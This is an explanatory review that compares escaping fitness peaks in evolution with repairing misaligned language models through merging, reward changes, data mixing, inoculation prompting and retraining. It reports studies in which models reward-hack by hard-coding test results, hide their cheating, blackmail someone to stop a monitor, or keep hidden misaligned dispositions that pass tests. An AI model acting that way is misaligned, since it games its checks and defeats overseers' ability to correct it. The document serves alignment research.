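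Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacterial populations that started with 100, 10,000 or a million cells on 50 very rugged landscapes. The largest populations usually took the biggest improvement available and were soon trapped. The middle-sized populations climbed more slowly and less predictably, but finished higher than the largest in 22% of runs. This share ranged from 2% to 54% across landscapes, and the advantage disappeared when the landscape was fairly smooth. The smallest populations almost never beat the largest, but most were still climbing when the simulation ended.

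Recombination can bring together two mutations that are harmful alone, but it can also separate them again. Altland, Fischer and colleagues (2010), in *Rare events in population genetics*, found that when a population has to wait a long time for its first successful double mutant, a little recombination shortens the wait if the fitness valley is shallow. If each mutation alone lowers fitness by 0.1% and the pair raises it by 10%, the best rate of recombination makes the escape about 12 times faster. But once the rate exceeds a critical value, close to the double mutant's advantage, the population stays stuck on the lower peak, because new double mutants mate with the common type and lose one of their mutations faster than selection can multiply them.

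Finally, changing the environment can let a population leave its fitness peak. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* explains that a genotype that is harmful under one kind of selection may be neutral or even beneficial under another. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes an example in which populations of computer programs evolved with a reward for performing a logical operation called EQU. Some were also penalized for performing an operation called AND. When the researchers tested both groups without the penalty, the populations that had evolved with it were fitter. This may be because the penalty lowered the old peak until the valley beside it became flat or led uphill.

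### Noise, copies and merged models

Noise in training is the nearest thing to drift. Developers can add noise by using smaller batches of examples, or raise the learning rate so that each step is larger. The likeness is loose, because changing a large model's weights in most random directions has little effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random changes big enough to matter soon destroyed the model's abilities.

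The most relevant test of raising the learning rate during fine-tuning found no benefit. Zhang and colleagues searched for better-aligned runs with an equally low training loss, and some runs used learning rates that jumped back up at intervals or rose and fell in cycles. Any advantage shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it were due to chance. But their fine-tuning was making a model misaligned, so we don't know whether raising the learning rate would help a misaligned model that has stalled during repair.

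A single training run has no counterpart to tunnelling, because its only model has to enter the valley. Developers can get a similar effect by copying the model, letting several copies get worse for a while under different training, and keeping the original in case none of them recovers. The temporary decline harms a developer less than it harms a population, since nobody has to use the intermediate models.

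Merging models resembles genetic recombination, except that merging usually averages the weights, while offspring inherit each gene from one parent or the other. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. One adapter, trained on bad medical advice, had made the model broadly misaligned. Mixing it equally with a harmless adapter left at most 1% of the broad misalignment, while mixing it equally with an adapter trained on risky financial advice left more than 90%.

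A random adapter of the same size also reduced the misalignment, so much of the effect may come from shrinking the bad weight change rather than from anything good in the harmless adapter. The narrow harm faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. With a mix of 40% harmless adapter in the Qwen model, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical behaviour. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions might release it while it was still giving dangerous medical advice.

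Merging also failed to produce a strong ability from two parents that were weak at it. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. Two adapters, each trained on one task, extracted a hidden word at most 9.5% of the time. An adapter trained on both tasks together reached 23.7%, but the best merge of the two reached only 12.6%. If good goals and openness work well only when a model learns them together, merging adapters trained separately on each may also fail.

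### Changing what the score rewards

Changing the reward is the closest match to a biological route, because it reshapes the landscape as a new environment does. In the example of the coding assistant that cheats and hides it, the valley disappears if admitting to cheating scores 0.95 instead of 0.2. The change could be temporary. By the same arithmetic, the developers could restore the original scores once the assistant was open in more than 90% of its answers, and it would still climb to the aligned corner.

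Li's results suggest that training a model to admit mistakes can also make it more open about hidden objectives. They don't show whether this openness makes the model's goals easier to improve.

Developers can also adjust a penalty as training proceeds. *IR³* (2026) proposes dividing the reward into a legitimate part and a part earned by reward hacking. In one version, the penalty on the second part rises whenever hacking exceeds a set limit and falls once hacking is under control. As with an imperfect monitor, the model may switch to any kind of cheating that the estimate of hacking misses.

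### Adding good examples

Reward-based training teaches a model little if it almost never behaves well. A short round of supervised training can teach the behaviour first, which helped in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If this raises the probability of a good answer from one in 10,000 to 5%, the share of eight-sample groups with at least one good answer rises from less than one in a thousand to about a third.

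Mixing supervised training into reinforcement learning need not harm a model's abilities. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and interspersed supervised batches of harmless general conversation. Accuracy on 100 new problems was 66% before training, 91% after GRPO alone, 91% with 5% supervised data and 94% with 20%. The experiment measured only mathematics, so it does not show whether the model became better aligned.

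The main part of their study compared ways of preventing emergent misalignment while a model trains on bad data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with one of these defences each time:

- A penalty kept the model's answers close to those of the aligned starting model.
- Steering added an internal direction for "evil" behaviour during training, so that the weights had less reason to move that way, and removed it afterwards.
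- An inoculation prompt told the model during training that it was evil.
- Extra data mixed in 5% of harmless conversations, either chosen at random or selected for the purpose.

The second column of the table averages their results across the four bad datasets. The other two columns show how much the defences reduced performance on two harmless tasks: algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, and the mathematics training with GRPO.

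| Defence | Misaligned answers | Correct on altered algebra | Correct on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30% | 91% |
| Penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 88% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 35% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 35% | 91% |
| Random extra data | 2.2% | 29% | 91% |
| Selected extra data | 1.0% | 36% | not tested |

The penalty stopped the model from learning the altered algebra, but the model could still learn some unfamiliar tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in fine-tuning data, it answered 45% correctly with the penalty and 42% with no defence. Steering ruined the reward-based training. Selected data offered the best compromise. The results for misalignment and algebra come from one run each, so small differences mean little.

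To select the data, Kaczér and colleagues measured how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predicted each answer, and kept the answers with the largest relative gap. If the average loss on an answer is 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones, the gap is 50%, while for small talk it might be 2%. Training on an answer with a large gap pushes a model away from misalignment much more strongly. The researchers left out refusals because too many made the model's answers incoherent. The method worked for insecure code even though the misaligned models used for selection had been trained only on the other three subjects, which makes it useful for developers who want to train a model on a wider range of contexts but don't know in advance which ones matter.

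All these defences started with an aligned model. If the model were misaligned, the penalty would do harm by holding it close to its bad behaviour. Selected data should still help, but choosing it requires an aligned model for comparison.

### Giving bad behaviour an innocent reason

Sometimes developers know that their data or reward encourages bad behaviour but cannot fix it. They can instead change the instructions through *inoculation prompting*, in which they ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompt and remove the request afterwards. Two groups introduced the method in 2025 in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

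Tan and colleagues think it works because the request makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose a single adjustable number controls the probability p of a bad answer, as in the earlier example of slow learning. Supervised training on that answer then pushes the number up at a rate of 1 − p. If the model would give the bad answer 10% of the time normally and 90% of the time when asked to misbehave, the push is 0.9 without the request and 0.1 with it.

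In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model was trained entirely on examples of cheating, in which the programming answer hard-coded the result of a test. For two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, apparently because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed most of the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

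The wording matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, but safety-trained models may refuse to follow such prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to produce either the narrow harm or broad misalignment. The method can also do harm if the data are clean. When Wichers and colleagues used it on harmless Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions.

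These experiments used supervised training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the method in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to earn a reward, and repeated each condition five times. The models learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. When the training prompt said cheating was acceptable in this case, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

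They also tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A developer who relied on the model's statements about cheating would have expected it to be less misaligned than those models.

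Not all results in reinforcement learning are favourable. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it, so training had tied the cheating to the prompt without removing it.

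That means the bad behaviour can return, as Dubiński and colleagues found with several other remedies. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this by replacing the English request with an invented token that users cannot type. They taught a frozen model the token's meaning, used the token as the inoculation prompt, and then deleted it. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English request after ordinary inoculation made 32% of answers misaligned. With the deleted token, the figure was 0.1%.

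The method did not work for flattery or harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the good behaviour it was supposed to learn. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the bad behaviour rather than erasing it. An attacker with access to the weights could bring much of it back in two of the three models. They also tested a version of gradient routing, the method that confines bad behaviour to extra weights and then deletes them. Gradient routing usually left less of the bad behaviour but could reduce the model's abilities more. On one programming task, a Gemma model wrote correct code 32% of the time after gradient routing and 63% after training with the token.

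Inoculation is therefore most useful before a model becomes misaligned, or to stop further training from making it more misaligned. It does not push an already misaligned model toward alignment.

### Repair the model or go back?

Developers can repair a model without knowing how the problem began, but they need a score that favours aligned behaviour in every kind of situation that matters, and tests that would reveal any remaining misalignment. To retrain from an earlier copy instead, they need to know roughly when the problem began and what caused it. Otherwise they may choose a copy that already has the problem, or repeat the training that produced it.

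The last saved model that passes the tests may not be early enough to restart from, as the history of citrate use suggests. Developers could use Blount's method and restart training from models saved at several points, to see from which point on the misalignment keeps coming back. That would be expensive for a large model, but a smaller one trained the same way might give a rough answer.

Going back also discards whatever the model has learned since. That loss may be small if the problem appeared late, as it usually did in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but it could be enormous if the problem began in pretraining. However, Tice and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the last 1% of pretraining can have much of the effect of changing all of it.

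The choice depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose repair leaves a hidden bad disposition in 30% of cases and retraining from an earlier copy does so in 5%. The table shows the chance that a model that passes the tests still has the disposition, assuming the tests never fail a good model.

| Share of bad models the tests catch | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 1% |
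| 20% | 26% | 4% |

Repair may be an acceptable risk if the tests are good and retraining is very expensive. When the tests are poor, passing them is weak evidence that the model is aligned, so developers have to rely on what they know about how it was made. Repair may turn out even worse than the table suggests if developers repeat it until the model passes, because this selects for misaligned models that pass the tests as well as for aligned ones.

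If developers can remove the cause, retraining is therefore the safer choice when a model may be hiding its misalignment, when the disposition shows up mainly in situations that are hard to test, or when useful skills may have come to depend on the disposition.

Developers who choose repair should still keep early copies of the model. An aligned copy can serve as a teacher for the misaligned model, the reference model for a penalty, or the standard for selecting training data. If the earliest saved copy is already misaligned, developers need another source of good behaviour.
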